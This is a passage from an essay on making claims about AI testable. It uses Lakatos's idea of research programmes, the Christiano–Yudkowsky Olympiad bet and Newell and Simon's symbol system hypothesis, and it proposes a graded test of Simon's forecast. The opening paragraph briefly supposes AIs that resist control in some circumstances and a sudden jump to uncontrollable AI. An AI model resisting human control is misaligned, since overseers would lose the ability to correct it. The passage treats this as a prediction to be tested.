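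The core claim of the rival programme is that AI is like other technologies, which people make safe by fixing problems as they appear. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They already knew this when they wrote, so it isn't a new fact in Lakatos's sense. But their view does imply a new fact, that AIs will go through a long period when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will be able to correct serious failures during that period. A sudden jump from controllable to uncontrollable AI would refute this prediction, but it would also do great harm.

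Sceptics who expected AI's abilities to stay far below human level have a worse record. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT was released, most AI researchers, including himself, thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. Saying afterwards that such systems "just predict the next word" defends the sceptical view without predicting anything the systems will fail to do.

Few people on either side have bet on their disagreements. By one account, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to agree on bets with Yudkowsky and got almost nowhere, though Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, disputes this. The two did settle on the International Mathematical Olympiad as a subject. Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI won gold in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor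 of about two, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

Neither programme is clearly progressive or clearly degenerating, and Lakatos's test can't settle the matter quickly. Neural network research, for example, looked like a degenerating programme in 1970. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* mentions the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's objection that the method is "anarchism in disguise", because it never requires scientists to abandon a degenerating programme.

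### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon showed that a sweeping claim about intelligence can be at least partly testable. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores patterns that stand for things, combines them into larger structures, and creates, copies, changes and destroys those structures. They defined general intelligent action as behaviour with the same scope as human intelligence.

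Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the cell theory in biology and the germ theory of disease, which are also broad statements that guide research, and they accepted that it might be false. This position answers Dreyfus's charge of alchemy better than Simon's predictions did. But the two halves of the hypothesis have different logical forms.

"Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system *can* be organised to be intelligent. Like a forecast that something will happen "some day", this claim can't be refuted by failures, because a thousand failed programs wouldn't show that the next one must fail. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. One intelligent thing that isn't a symbol system would refute this.

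How well the evidence supports Newell and Simon's hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. In their broad sense, a digital computer is a symbol system, so any program that runs on one is further evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. The language models of 2026 are then the strongest support so far. But on this reading, no computer program could be evidence against the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, and the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that computers can be intelligent.

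Newell and Simon clearly hoped for more. They also proposed that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying structures until they reach a solution, and their own programs used symbols that a person could read. Language models work mainly by multiplying large arrays of numbers, few of which stand for anything by themselves. If "symbol" means what it meant in Newell and Simon's programs, these models are strong evidence against the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. A defender can reply that the models read and write words, often reason in written steps, and may have learned something like symbols inside the network. Researchers can investigate whether the network contains such symbols, so at least that part of the defence can be examined.

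In Lakatos's terms, the programme that Newell and Simon built on the hypothesis was progressive for a while, producing theorem provers and then expert systems. Since the 2010s, most of the surprising results have come from neural networks. The broad form of their hypothesis has held up best, but it is also the hardest to refute.

### A testable version of Simon's forecast

Simon made the sweeping forecast that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." Someone repeating it in 2026 could make it testable by deciding exactly what each vague term means.

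| Simon's wording | Testable version |
|---|---|
| "machines" | Any AI systems and robots that a large company can buy or hire |
| "capable" | Can complete the task for no more than a worker's pay |
| "any work" | At least 90% of 1,000 tasks |
| "a man" | An average worker with five years' experience |
| "within twenty years" | By 31 December 2035 |

The organisers would draw the tasks at random from the roughly 19,000 in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, giving more weight to those that take up more working time. They would keep the sample secret so that developers couldn't train for it. Experienced workers would grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. If machines passed about 90% of the sample, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

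Intermediate tests mean that nobody has to wait until 2035 to learn anything. One might require machines to complete 90% of the desk-based tasks and 30% of the physical ones by the end of 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives the final claim a 50% chance. She thinks machines have an 80% chance of passing the 2030 test if the final claim is going to come true, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If they pass, her probability should rise to

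$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 73\%.$$

If they fail, her estimate should fall to about 22%. A sceptic who starts at 10% but agrees with her about the test should rise to 23% if they pass. The two would still disagree, but they would have said in advance what would change their minds and by how much.

Andreessen's essay also suggests an economic test. He argued that if machines replaced all existing human labour, productivity would grow faster than ever before and the prices of existing goods would fall almost to zero. Productivity in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1940s, so such a change would be easy to see. But slow growth wouldn't refute Simon's claim about what machines can do, because companies might not be using machines that could do the work.

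The testable version covers much less than the original claim. Simon wrote "any", but the test allows for failure on 10% of tasks, and those could be the ones that keep people in their jobs. A job also involves more than its listed tasks, as with radiologists, because somebody has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it. A sample of tasks drawn in 2026 leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. If machines fail the test in 2035, that refutes only the forecast for that date. The forecaster can then predict 2045 instead, although the miss stays on her record.

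Superintelligence is even harder to test this way. Workers can judge whether a machine has matched them, but they may not be able to tell which of two plans is better if both are better than any they could have produced. Tests of superhuman ability therefore work best where the result can be checked, as with a mathematical proof, a forecast or an engine. Catastrophe scenarios often depend on long-term strategy and persuasion, which nobody can check as well.
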